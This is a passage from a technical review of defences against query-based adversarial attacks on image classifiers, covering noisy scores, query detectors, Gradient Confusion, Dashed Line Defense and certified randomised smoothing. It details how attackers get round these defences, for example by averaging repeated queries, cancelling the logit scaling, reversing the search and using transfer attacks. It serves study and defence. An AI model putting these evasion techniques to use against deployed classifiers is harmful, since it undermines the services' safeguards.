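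The most extreme version of the second option is to draw the noise once for the whole model. For example, the owner could add noise to the parameters, discard the original model and answer every query from the altered one. All the answers are then post-processing of a single private release, so ε doesn't grow however many queries arrive. XRand applies a similar idea to explanations by randomising its choice of important features only once.

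This guarantee hides the gradient of the original model, but the attacker needs to fool the altered one, which returns exact scores just as a privately trained model does. Redrawing the noise from time to time doesn't solve this either, because an attacker who can send two queries between redraws is in the easier of the two situations that Duchi and colleagues analysed in 2013.

### Detecting similar queries

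Another defence leaves the answers unchanged and tries to detect the attack. Estimating a gradient takes many queries close to one input, which ordinary users rarely send. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes storing recent queries and comparing each new one with them. *Blacklight* (2020) argues that this detector clears its memory after each detection and catches only a small share of the queries, so a persistent attacker can continue from other accounts. Its own detector compares short fingerprints of each image with those of past queries from all users.

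Any such detector needs a threshold for how similar queries can be before it flags them. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) prove in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that a given false-alarm rate limits the detection rate, and that this limit falls as the attacker's queries spread out. On ImageNet, Blacklight and another detector both became much less effective once the spread exceeded 0.01. A wider step also reduces the effect of noisy scores, so an attacker facing both defences has two reasons to widen it. The only reason to keep the step small is the curvature of the score, which makes gradient estimates from wider steps less accurate.

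More recent detectors analyse the sequence of queries. *Mind the Gap* measures the angle between successive changes to the input. In high dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular and almost equally long, so an attacker who sends x + μu₁, x − μu₁ and then x + μu₂ produces two changes at an angle of about 135 degrees, whatever the step size. The detector caught over 99% of such attacks on CIFAR-10, even when the attacker varied the step size or mixed in unrelated images. *Mind the Gap* trained and tested the detector on the same six attacks, so it may do worse against a new one.

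*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a detector that checks whether the scores of similar queries depend on earlier ones, as they do when an attacker uses each answer to choose the next query. This helps separate attacks from innocent sequences such as the frames of a surveillance video. In the paper's tests, the detection rate reached 100% with false alarms at no more than 6%, compared with 97% detection and 42% false alarms for another leading detector. Even a 6% false-alarm rate could be a heavy burden for a large service. Lee and colleagues also warn that many detectors use a fast approximation of similarity, and that an attacker can exploit the difference between the approximation and the true similarity.

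If a detector reliably stopped every attack within 50 queries across all the attacker's accounts, the owner would need to add only enough noise for 50 releases. But the detection rates come from experiments with particular attacks, so the combined defence would no longer have a proof that holds against every attacker. A detector also cannot notice an attacker preparing an adversarial example on a surrogate model, because this sends no queries to the service. The attacker needs to contact the service only once, to use the example.

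## Do noisy scores stop query-based attacks in experiments?

Since 2019, several groups have attacked models that return noisy answers and counted how often the attacks succeed. They chose the amount of noise mainly by its effect on accuracy and did not calculate ε. Their experiments therefore test whether noise spoils the attacker's estimates, which is the mechanism behind the DAIS proposal, but do not test the differential privacy guarantee.

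Calculating ε would often have been pointless because the noise was so small. A common choice is to add noise with σ = 0.01 to every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two CIFAR-10 images a straight-line distance of 1 apart (a usual limit for attacks) are then separated by 100 standard deviations of the noise, and Dong and colleagues consider a separation of 6 almost no privacy. The experiments also gave attackers scores but no explanations, so they cover only part of what the DAIS researchers wanted to protect.

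### Four places to put the noise

Random Noise Defense, which Qin and colleagues analysed in 2021, adds the noise to the input. When the user sends x, the service returns f(x + σv), where v is a list of n independent standard normal numbers. The model classifies a slightly grainy copy of the photograph, sometimes incorrectly.

Khan and colleagues added noise to the model's output probabilities. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the success rate of an attack that uses random directions fell from 100% to 73% with σ = 0.01 and to 2% with σ = 0.1. Later versions of the defence add the noise to the logits, the raw class scores. Logits have no fixed range, so the model's owner would have to clip them before any differential privacy guarantee, with its ε, could apply.

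A third method adds noise to the values that one layer of the network passes to the next. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) call this randomised features in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*. The noise disturbs the score more when the score is more sensitive to that layer. When they moved an image one step towards an adversarial example on a CIFAR-10 network, this sensitivity grew relative to the score's sensitivity to the input, so the attacker's signal may get noisier as the attack proceeds.

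In random logit scaling, the service multiplies all the logits by one random positive number m, drawn afresh for each query. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, usually draw m between 0.5 and 10. The order of the classes stays the same, so the label never changes. The spam filter's logit is 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.5, and the first two queries in the original attack had logits of 0.44 and 0.36. If the service draws m = 2 for the first and m = 5 for the second, the spammer sees scores of 0.707 and 0.858, and the estimate of the first gradient entry is −7.6 instead of 0.96.

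The noise in these methods makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the noisy model's average answer equals the original model's answer, in which case the two models have the same adversarial examples.

### What the ratio of the two noises determines

Qin and colleagues' first theorem concerns an attacker who estimates the gradient from the scores at x + μu and x, and steps against it. Suppose the attacker wants to reach a point where the squared gradient is, on average, below a target t. The number of queries this takes is at most proportional to

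(σ/μ + 1/√2)² · n³L⁵r / (at²),

where L is the fastest rate at which the score can change, r is the size of change the attacker may make, and a is the error the attacker tolerates from the blurring that a step of size μ causes. The defence appears only in the first bracket, through the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's step. Compared with no noise, the bound is about 6 times as high when σ equals μ and about 230 times as high when σ is ten times μ.

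This is an upper bound for one attack, so raising it doesn't prove that this attack or any other takes longer. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) make the same objection in *Dashed Line Defense* and point out that a defender needs lower bounds.

For this estimator, a direct calculation shows that input noise multiplies the variance of each estimate by about 1 + 2(σ/μ)² if the score is roughly linear over the distances involved. The attacker then needs 3 times as many random directions for the same accuracy when σ = μ, and 201 times as many when σ = 10μ. The ratio σ/μ therefore matters, but the attacker chooses μ. Qin and colleagues found that an attack of this type succeeded on almost all CIFAR-10 images when σ and μ were both 0.01.

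Many of the strongest attacks don't estimate a gradient at all. Square Attack changes a randomly placed square of the image, asks for the new scores, and keeps the change if the correct class has lost ground to its closest rival. Noise harms such an attack only when it reverses the comparison. With random normal directions and a locally linear score, input noise does this with probability

(1/π) · arctan(√2 · σ/μ),

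which is 4.5% when σ is a tenth of μ, 30% when they are equal and 48% when σ is ten times μ. It never reaches 50%, so the attacker always keeps some advantage over tossing a coin. Nguyen and colleagues' theorem contains the same kind of function, and they note that the protection levels off as the noise grows.

Qin and colleagues have a theorem for these attacks too, but it gives an upper bound on the probability of a reversal, and a defender would want a lower bound. For random normal directions, their bound is also at least about 2σ/μ, so it exceeds 1 and is uninformative whenever the noise is more than half the attacker's step, as it is at the noise levels they recommend.

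### Results with up to 10,000 queries

Dashtbani and colleagues compared the four methods on 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attacks could change every pixel by up to 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels. NES (natural evolution strategies) estimates the gradient from random directions. SignHunter flips the signs of the changes to blocks of pixels and keeps the flips that help the attack. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

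| Defence | CIFAR-10: NES | Square | SignHunter | ImageNet: NES | Square | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 99.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Input noise, σ = 0.01 | 96.3 | 89.8 | 73.7 | 97.0 | 85.9 | 64.5 |
| Input noise, σ = 0.02 | 88.4 | 79.0 | 60.3 | 83.8 | 75.5 | 52.2 |
| Output noise on logits | 87.4 | 66.2 | 43.1 | 78.4 | 87.8 | 76.5 |
| Randomised features | 84.9 | 70.9 | 45.1 | 79.6 | 77.5 | 58.0 |
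| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 79.4 | 59.9 | 18.8 | 57.8 | 59.6 | 24.5 |

On CIFAR-10, every kind of noise weakened NES, the attack that estimates gradients, less than the other two attacks. This is probably because NES combines 30 samples before each step on this dataset, which averages out some of the noise, while the other two act on single comparisons. The noise weakened SignHunter most, although SignHunter needed far fewer queries than NES against an undefended model. A defence that appears strong against search attacks may therefore still fail to stop gradient estimation.

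Input noise with σ = 0.01 reduced accuracy by just under one percentage point on each data set. Doubling the noise reduced it by 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on ImageNet. Output noise reduced accuracy by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on ImageNet, randomised features reduced it by 0.6 and 0.2, and logit scaling did not reduce it. When Dashtbani and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.1 instead of 0.05, Square Attack succeeded on at least 93% of CIFAR-10 images against every defence in the table on the same network.

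Success is also harder to define when the model's output is random. Nguyen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model's average answer is wrong. A looser test that stops at the first wrong label would also count errors caused by the noise alone. Such errors may explain why doubling the input noise in Dashtbani and colleagues' experiments raised the success rate of another attack, Bandit, from 47% to 55% on CIFAR-10.

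### The October 2026 comparison

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, October 2026) reports a newer comparison, with 1,000 images per data set and at most 1,000 queries per image. It includes two defences that are not random. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), from 2022, changes the scores so that an attack's progress looks like failure over parts of the range. The other, Gradient Confusion, is the paper's own proposal.

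The CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, are for a ResNet-18 network. The first two attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.05. The third could change the image by a Euclidean distance of up to 1. The fourth, BruSLe, could change only a few pixels, but by any amount.

| Defence | Accuracy loss (points) | Square, per-pixel limit | SignHunter | Square, distance limit | BruSLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
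| None | – | 99.4 | 99.0 | 87.8 | 79.8 |
| Input noise, σ = 0.01 | 1.0 | 80.5 | 66.5 | 24.9 | 82.9 |
| Output noise on logits, σ = 1 | 0.6 | 64.1 | 38.8 | 21.0 | 68.6 |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 47.3 | 21.1 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| AAA | 0.1 | 43.4 | 32.1 | 9.8 | 66.8 |
| Gradient Confusion | 0 | 30.7 | 14.5 | 4.2 | 38.6 |

The defences work much better when the attacker can make only small changes. Input noise cut Square Attack's success by about 63 points under the distance limit but by only 19 under the per-pixel limit, which permits a total distance of up to 2.8. It gave no protection against BruSLe, which makes large changes to single pixels that alter the score too much for faint noise to hide.

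The ranking is less clear on ImageNet. On a ResNet-50, input noise and output noise each reduced Square Attack's success rate under the per-pixel limit from 99.5% to about 83.5%, while logit scaling reduced it to 59.8% and AAA to 47.1%. On a vision transformer, a newer type of network, Gradient Confusion reduced the attack's success rate from 97.9% to 33.8%, and AAA reduced it to 26.7%. AAA also did better against SignHunter on the transformer, where the attack's success rate was 15.1% with AAA and 21.4% with Gradient Confusion. Across these two networks, output noise reduced accuracy by 1.7 to 1.8 points and input noise by 0.2, while Gradient Confusion did not reduce it.

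Gradient Confusion alters the scores more than competing defences do. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the absolute changes to all the class probabilities added up to 0.58 on average (the maximum is 2), compared with 0.33 for logit scaling and 0.11 for input noise. Some of its lead may come from this larger change rather than from a better method. The comparison also leaves out NES, which needed about 1,400 queries on average to fool an undefended ImageNet model in the earlier tests and so would have run out of queries on many images.

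### How Gradient Confusion misdirects an attacker

Random noise makes the attacker's gradient estimate less precise but leaves it right on average, whereas Gradient Confusion aims to point the estimate in the wrong direction. For each query, the service computes how the gap between its top two scores changes with the input. It then looks for altered scores that would make this gap appear to change in a different direction, while keeping the same top class and staying close to the true scores. Repeating a query doesn't help the attacker because the service always returns the same answer.

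The lack of randomness also rules out differential privacy. Suppose two neighbouring secrets, such as two gradients, lead to different answers, and let S contain only the answer for the first. The probability of an answer in S is 1 under the first secret and 0 under the second, so the definition requires 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ. Whatever the value of ε, this holds only if δ is 1, which would allow any mechanism. A deterministic service is therefore private only if it gives the same answer for both secrets. Logit scaling is random, but two secrets that lead to different labels remain perfectly distinguishable, so it fails for the same reason.

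Javeri and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often a search attack errs, which is the kind of bound a defender needs. If θ is the angle between the true gradient and the gradient implied by the altered scores, the attack makes the wrong decision about a random direction with probability at least θ/π minus a correction that grows with the attacker's step size. The bound covers only one step of the attack. For gradient estimation, they give only another upper bound.

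The measured angles are surprisingly small. For ten ImageNet photographs, the average angle ranged from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees, with many near 50. A direction 50 degrees from the true gradient has a cosine of 0.64 with it, far higher than the 0.08 an attacker gets from 1,000 exact score pairs. On CIFAR-10 the average was only 25 to 28 degrees, so by the paper's formula a search attack with small steps would still make the right decision about 85% of the time.

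Misdirection by such angles doesn't seem enough to cut the success rate from 99% to 31%. Square Attack's successes against Gradient Confusion on CIFAR-10 took 11 queries on average, compared with 112 against the undefended model. Such quick successes probably depended little on the scores, and may have come from images where a few large random changes are enough to fool the model. On the other images, the search may have become stuck at a point that looks like a minimum only in the altered scores. An attacker who recognised this could try to move the search away from that point.

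### What happens when the attacker adapts?

An attacker can try to counter random noise by averaging repeated answers to the same query. Khan and colleagues found that even 100 repeats did not help their attacker. But they tested ZOO, which changes one feature at a time by a very small step, so the noise in each estimate was probably so large that reducing it tenfold by averaging made no difference.

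Dashtbani and colleagues got a different result with Square Attack on CIFAR-10. The table shows its success rate in per cent.

| Defence | No repeats | 10 repeats | 25 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, σ = 0.01 | 56.8 | 82.7 | 97.0 |
| Output noise on logits | 56.5 | 69.9 | 87.2 |
| Randomised features | 58.9 | 71.6 | 84.9 |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5 | 55.5 | 62.5 |

The attacker with ten repeats could use 10,000 queries and the attacker with none could use 1,000, so part of the gain comes from the larger budget. In another of their tests, however, ten times as many queries without repeats raised the success rate against input noise by only about 10 points, from 76% to 86%. (The starting rates of 57% and 76% seem to be for the same attack, so small differences between tables may not mean much.) Qin and colleagues kept the total at 10,000 queries, and ten repeats still raised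 Square Attack's success against input noise from 70% to 88% on CIFAR-10 and from 65% to 83% on ImageNet.

Their attackers did better still when they could also tune the step size. Against input noise with σ = 0.02, NES succeeded on 95% of CIFAR-10 images and Square Attack on 88%. In a separate test with the step size μ fixed at 0.001, a twentieth of σ, NES succeeded on only 52%. Much of the apparent protection in that test came from the attacker's poor choice of step size.

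Input noise was more useful when combined with other defences. After Qin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on noisy images, it could tolerate noise of σ = 0.05. This noise reduced the success rate of NES to 48% and of Square Attack to 62%, with an accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 96.6% for the original model. Square Attack succeeded on 50% of images against a model defended only by adversarial training. Adding noise to that model reduced this to 27%, but accuracy was then 87.4%.

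Logit scaling has a weakness that averaging doesn't exploit. All the logits in one answer share the same m, so the attacker can cancel it by dividing one difference between logits by another. If three classes have logits of 3, 2 and 0, the gap between the first and second is a third of the gap between the first and third for any m. This ratio is zero exactly where the top two classes tie, so the attacker can use it to track the search without any noise. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the service returns the scaled logits, so the attacker can calculate the ratio directly. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can use the differences between their logarithms instead, unless a large m has pushed the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that rounding destroys the information. Neither Dashtbani and colleagues nor Javeri and colleagues tried this attack.

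Gradient Confusion has not been tested against an attack designed for it either. Javeri and colleagues tested it on the vision transformer with ten repeats per query, which makes sense only against random defences, and with a method that Dashtbani and colleagues had designed against AAA. These attacks succeeded 24.0% and 30.1% of the time, compared with 33.8% for the ordinary Square Attack. The higher of the two adapted attacks' success rates was 36.2% against logit scaling and 40.5% against AAA. A better test of Gradient Confusion might use the scores that it does not optimise. To save computing time, Gradient Confusion optimises only 20 of the 1,000 ImageNet scores and then rescales the whole list, so the ratios among the other 980 remain exact.

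### Dashed Line Defense

AAA can fail quickly once attackers know how it works. Its first version reversed the slope of the scores, so that getting closer to the class boundary looked like getting further away. An attacker only had to do the opposite of what the scores suggested. The second version makes the scores rise and fall in a wave. Dashtbani and colleagues defeated it by switching direction whenever the attack had made no progress for several steps, which raised Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% to 81.4%. Fu and colleagues describe the same tactic in Dashed Line Defense (February 2026).

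Their defence tries to make both directions unreliable. It divides the margin, the gap between the top two raw scores, into intervals of length 6. Within each interval, the reported value alternates between a rising line and a falling line, switching every 0.12 units. Suppose an attacker has brought the true margin down to 3.8 and the service reports 0.66. Reducing the true margin to 2.9 produces a report of 3.83, and reducing it to 2.8 produces 0.96. Both reports are higher than 0.66, so an ordinary search rejects both moves even though they reduce the true margin.

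Fu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with up to 2,500 queries each. They ran Square Attack with four tactics: the standard one, reversing, accepting a fixed share of moves that looked worse, and simulated annealing, which accepts many such moves at first and fewer later. The table gives the percentage of images that a WideResNet-50 still classified correctly, so higher numbers are better for the defender.

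| Tactic | No defence | Input noise, σ = 0.02 | AAA, first version | AAA, second version | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6 | 53.3 | 73.4 | 52.4 | 72.3 |
| Reversing | 5.9 | 55.7 | 22.2 | 36.8 | 71.9 |
| Accepting some worse moves | 36.4 | 53.1 | 70.8 | 55.8 | 64.8 |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1 | 56.2 | 61.9 | 55.9 | 60.9 |

The first version of AAA has the best result in the top row and the worst in the second, so testing it only against the standard attack would have been misleading. Dashed Line Defense has the highest minimum, at 60.9%, and also has the highest minimum on the two other networks tested.

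A better attack might lower that minimum, which comes from simulated annealing, an attack so weak that 58.1% of images survived it with no defence. Fu and colleagues also used only Square Attack. An attacker who averages over many nearby inputs would see a mixture of the rising and falling lines, and with Fu and colleagues' settings this average still rises by 0.2 for every unit of true margin. The dashes then act as large but ordinary noise, which a gradient estimator with a wide enough step could average away by using more queries.

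They prove that the standard attack has an exponentially small chance of beating a randomised version of the defence, even with unlimited queries. The proof assumes that the margin starts at 6 or more and that each step changes the scores only slightly. For example, if no step can change the margin by more than 0.5, the chance is at most 1 in 2,048. In the experiment, the standard attack succeeded on about 28% of the images, so the assumptions must have failed for many of them.

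### Attacks that need no scores

Logit scaling, AAA, Gradient Confusion and Dashed Line Defense all preserve the label, so they lose little or no accuracy. But this also means they do nothing against an attacker who uses only hard labels, as Dashtbani and colleagues and Fu and colleagues acknowledge. Hard-label attacks usually need more queries, though those that start from a good surrogate now need far fewer than they once did. Input noise and randomised features can change the label near a class boundary, so they also interfere with hard-label attacks.

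A transfer attack uses the service even less, because the attacker prepares the adversarial example on a surrogate and sends only the finished input. The spammer could train their own filter on similar mail, find that moving a message from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.52, 0.56) gets it past that filter, and send the altered message. The target filter gives this message a score of 0.475. Output noise of σ = 0.01 would push the score above 0.5, and so catch the message, only about once in 160 attempts. Noise strong enough to catch it often would also mislabel a lot of ordinary mail.

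Khan and colleagues say that output noise doesn't address transfer attacks and that stopping them will require changes to how models are designed and trained. Qin and colleagues left transfer attacks out of their experiments because building a surrogate model usually requires the target's training data, which an outsider can rarely get. This reason is weaker when a service's model was trained on public photographs or resembles one that anyone can download.

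## Can noise prove that no small change to an input will alter the answer?

Hard-label and transfer attacks get around noisy scores. With a certified defence, the model's owner computes a certified radius for each photograph, and a theorem guarantees that no change smaller than that radius will alter the prediction, however the attacker found the change. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues used differential privacy to build such a defence, called PixelDP. They treat the photograph as the database and its pixels as the records, so neighbouring databases are two inputs at most a distance r apart.

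### How PixelDP works

In the simplest version, the owner adds Gaussian noise to every pixel and sets σ by the standard Gaussian formula, with sensitivity r. The network then processes the noisy photograph. Because post-processing can't weaken differential privacy, the output scores have the same ε and δ.

Lecuyer and colleagues mostly add the noise after the network's first layer. The sensitivity is then r times the largest factor by which that layer can stretch a change to its input. Ordinary training would increase this factor until the noise hardly mattered, so they keep it at 1 or below. For ImageNet, they add the noise in a small separate network in front of an existing classifier, so they do not have to train the large classifier from scratch.

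The service runs the network many times on the same photograph, with new noise each time, and returns the class with the highest average score. Privacy limits how far this average can move. Let A(x) be the random score for one class and x′ any input within r of x. The average of a number between 0 and 1 equals the area under its tail probabilities, so

E[A(x)] = ∫₀¹ Pr[A(x) > t] dt ≤ ∫₀¹ (e^ε · Pr[A(x′) > t] + δ) dt = e^ε · E[A(x′)] + δ.

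The middle step applies the definition of differential privacy to the event A > t. The same inequality holds with x and x′ exchanged. Now let p be the top class's average score at x, and q the highest average of any other class. At x′, the top class must still have at least (p − δ)/e^ε, and no other class can have more than e^ε · q + δ. The prediction therefore stays the same if

p > e^(2ε) · q + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

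Suppose p = 0.80, q = 0.15, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. The right-hand side is 0.408 + 0.132 = 0.540, so the photograph passes. In the worst case, the top score falls to 0.455 and the runner-up rises to 0.297.

A δ of 0.05 would be alarming in a privacy guarantee for personal records, but here it only increases the gap needed between the scores. It doesn't give the proof a 5% chance of being wrong. The uncertainty comes from estimating the averages. With ten classes, 300 noisy copies and 95% confidence, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) places each average within 0.10 of its true value. The example's scores must then be treated as 0.70 and 0.25, and it fails. With 1,000 copies, the margin is 0.055 and the example passes. Lecuyer and colleagues typically needed about 300 copies to certify a prediction, which took 0.42 seconds instead of 0.01.

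### A tighter radius for the same scores

With σ = 0.25, the example covers changes only up to r = 0.049. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a much larger radius in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. In their version, which they call randomised smoothing, each noisy copy of the input votes for one class, and p and q are the probabilities of a vote for the top class and for the runner-up. The certified radius is

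R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For the example, R = 0.125 · (0.842 + 1.036) ≈ 0.235, nearly five times PixelDP's figure.

The formula follows from the limit on hypothesis tests that Dong and colleagues proved for Gaussian noise. The noisy copies of x and x′ come from two normal distributions with means r/σ standard deviations apart. An event with probability q under the first has probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ) under the second. Likewise, the top class has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) under the second. The two bounds are equal at r = R. The result also holds for averaged scores, because *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves the necessary bound for any function with values between 0 and 1.

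Cohen and colleagues also show that p and q alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. For any change longer than R, some classifier has the same vote probabilities at x but a different prediction after the change. With two classes, this classifier's decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the change.

The spammer's message at (0.6, 0.5) lies 0.08 from the spam filter's flat boundary. With σ = 0.25, about 62.6% of noisy copies fall on the spam side. For two classes, the formula reduces to σ · Φ⁻¹(p), which gives exactly 0.08. The spammer's original move of 0.1 is just outside this radius and still works. Smoothing doesn't change the labels of a filter with a flat boundary, so here it only measures the robustness the filter already had.

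PixelDP's radius is smaller mostly because it uses the standard noise formula, as the figures for the example at σ = 0.25 show. The smaller radius therefore doesn't mean that differential privacy is the wrong tool, although Cohen and colleagues dropped the term because their proof didn't use it.

| Method of proof | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| PixelDP with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05 | 0.049 |
| PixelDP with δ = 0.05 and the best ε | 0.072 |
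| PixelDP's condition with Balle and Wang's exact noise formula and the best ε and δ | 0.210 |
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.235 |

In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) derived Cohen and colleagues' radius from differential privacy by using the whole curve of possible hypothesis-test errors instead of a single pair of ε and δ.

### What smoothing does to the gradient

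Smoothing also limits the length of the input gradient. Let Z be a list of n independent normal numbers with standard deviation σ, and let f̄(x) be the average of f(x + Z), where f is a score between 0 and 1. By Stein's lemma, which *GREAT Score* (2023) uses for a similar purpose,

∇f̄(x) = E[Z · f(x + Z)] / σ².

The slope of f̄ along a direction v of length 1 is therefore E[(v·Z) · f(x + Z)]/σ². It is largest when f equals 1 wherever v·Z is positive and 0 everywhere else. The positive part of v·Z has an average of σ/√(2π), so

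‖∇f̄(x)‖ ≤ 1/(σ√(2π)).

At σ = 0.25 the limit is 1.60. The steeper spam filter from the discussion of gradient masking had gradients as long as 125, so smoothing would shorten the longest of them by a factor of almost 80.

This limit alone is enough for a certificate. In the example, the gap of 0.65 between the top two scores can shrink by at most 2 × 1.60 per unit of distance, so it can't close within a distance of 0.204. Cohen and colleagues' radius is a little larger because a score can't keep changing at the maximum rate as it moves away from 0.5.

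The guarantee therefore limits what an attacker can do with the gradient, but doesn't hide the gradient. An attacker with the exact gradient, every parameter and unlimited queries still can't find an adversarial example within R, because none exists. Composition doesn't weaken this result. Lecuyer and colleagues point out that the averaged answer isn't meant to be private, so the rules for adding up privacy loss don't apply to it.

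Repeated queries can still exploit the sampling error. If an input isn't truly robust and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing a false certificate, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one. An attacker who controls the random numbers could do more damage. Cohen and colleagues' service abstains when the vote is too close, and they note that an attacker can force frequent abstentions with a change slightly smaller than R.

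### Smoothing makes the gradient easier to estimate

Qin and colleagues object that taking a majority over many noisy copies slows the service down and can help an attacker estimate the gradient. For example, with the steeper spam filter, small steps near the spammer's message gave a gradient of zero before smoothing. After smoothing with σ = 0.25, the score is 0.626 and the gradient is (1.21, −0.91), which points in exactly the right direction.

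Suppose the spammer measures the first entry with two queries and a step of μ = 0.1. If each answer comes from one noisy copy, the error is about 3.3, far larger than the entry. If the service averages 100 copies per answer, the error falls to 0.33, and with 10,000 copies it falls to 0.033. Without the service's averaging, the spammer would need thousands of queries to average out the noise.

Returning only the winning label would hide the averaged score. The owner would also have to withhold the certified radius, because with two classes anyone who knows σ can calculate p from that radius.

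Smoothing a network also makes explanations more revealing. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a SmoothGrad map of the original network, made with the same noise, is the exact gradient of the smoothed score. In Quan and colleagues' experiments, SmoothGrad helped score attacks much less than the plain gradient did, but those attacks targeted an ordinary network. For an attack on a smoothed network, the SmoothGrad map of the original network would be the same as the plain gradient of the smoothed one.

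This helps the attacker only with changes larger than the certified radius and with photographs that the owner can't certify, so the size of the radius matters a great deal.

### How much can smoothing certify?

In Lecuyer and colleagues' ImageNet tests, accuracy without an attack was 77.5% for the undefended network, 68.3% for a PixelDP network designed for r = 0.1, and 37.7% for one designed for r = 1. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 95.5%, 87.0% and 44.3%. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. The ImageNet network designed for r = 0.1 had a certified accuracy of 59% at a radius of 0.09.

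The PixelDP network designed for r = 0.1 used noise with a σ of about 0.25. Cohen and colleagues added noise with the same σ to the input pixels of another ImageNet network, which reached 67% accuracy without an attack and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. The networks differ, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the proof. For scale, a change of size 1 could turn one black pixel white or alter 1,000 pixels by eight brightness levels each.

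The noise must be large to certify a useful radius. With 100,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 3.8σ. Many query-defence experiments add noise with σ = 0.01 to the input, which could therefore certify a radius of no more than 0.04.

Much of the progress since 2019 has come from better classifiers of noisy images. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed using a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise, to clean each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier votes on it. The certificate still holds because the cleaning is part of the function that receives the noisy input. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) report ImageNet results for this method and for two that choose σ separately for each image. The table also includes Cohen and colleagues' results, with dashes where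 their summary gives no figure. All numbers are percentages.

| Method | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, σ = 0.25 | 67 | 49 | – | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues, σ = 0.5 | 57 | – | 37 | – | 19 |
| Diffusion cleaning, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Diffusion cleaning, σ = 1 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
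| Multiscale (2024), σ chosen per image | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing (2025), σ chosen per image | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Sun and colleagues use one smoothed model to choose σ and another to classify the image. Their theorem, which they checked in the proof assistant Lean, requires the chosen σ to stay the same throughout the certified region, so the final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii. They report improvements of 9% to 17% over Multiscale at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. But diffusion cleaning with a fixed σ of 0.5 does better than their method at each of those radii. Choosing σ per image, however, lets one system also certify some images at a radius of 2.

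Quan and colleagues' score attacks succeeded on 83.3% of ImageNet photographs when the service returned a plain gradient explanation and the attack could change each image by up to 1.25. Diffusion cleaning with σ = 0.5 classifies 74.4% of images correctly and certifies 34.8% against changes of up to 1.5. If both groups measured distance on the same pixel scale, no attack limited to 1.25 could succeed on more than about 53% of the correctly classified images, whatever explanation the service returned. Quan and colleagues' hard-label attacks could make changes ten times as large, which none of these certificates cover.

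In diffusion cleaning, the diffusion model misestimates some of the noise, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) address this by training the classifier on the noise patterns that cause the most harmful mistakes. They report the best certified accuracy to date on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

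Sampling is still slow. Using 10,000 noisy copies, Sun and colleagues took 14 seconds to certify one image with a fixed σ and 23 seconds with their own method. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this work. It approximates the network with a linear function near the input and samples from a simple distribution of scores instead of running the network on noisy copies. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices and higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing.

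However, the confidence interval in this method covers the error from sampling the simple distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's real behaviour under noise. Unless a separate bound limits that difference, the radius is an estimate, and the accuracy figures aren't comparable with those in the table.

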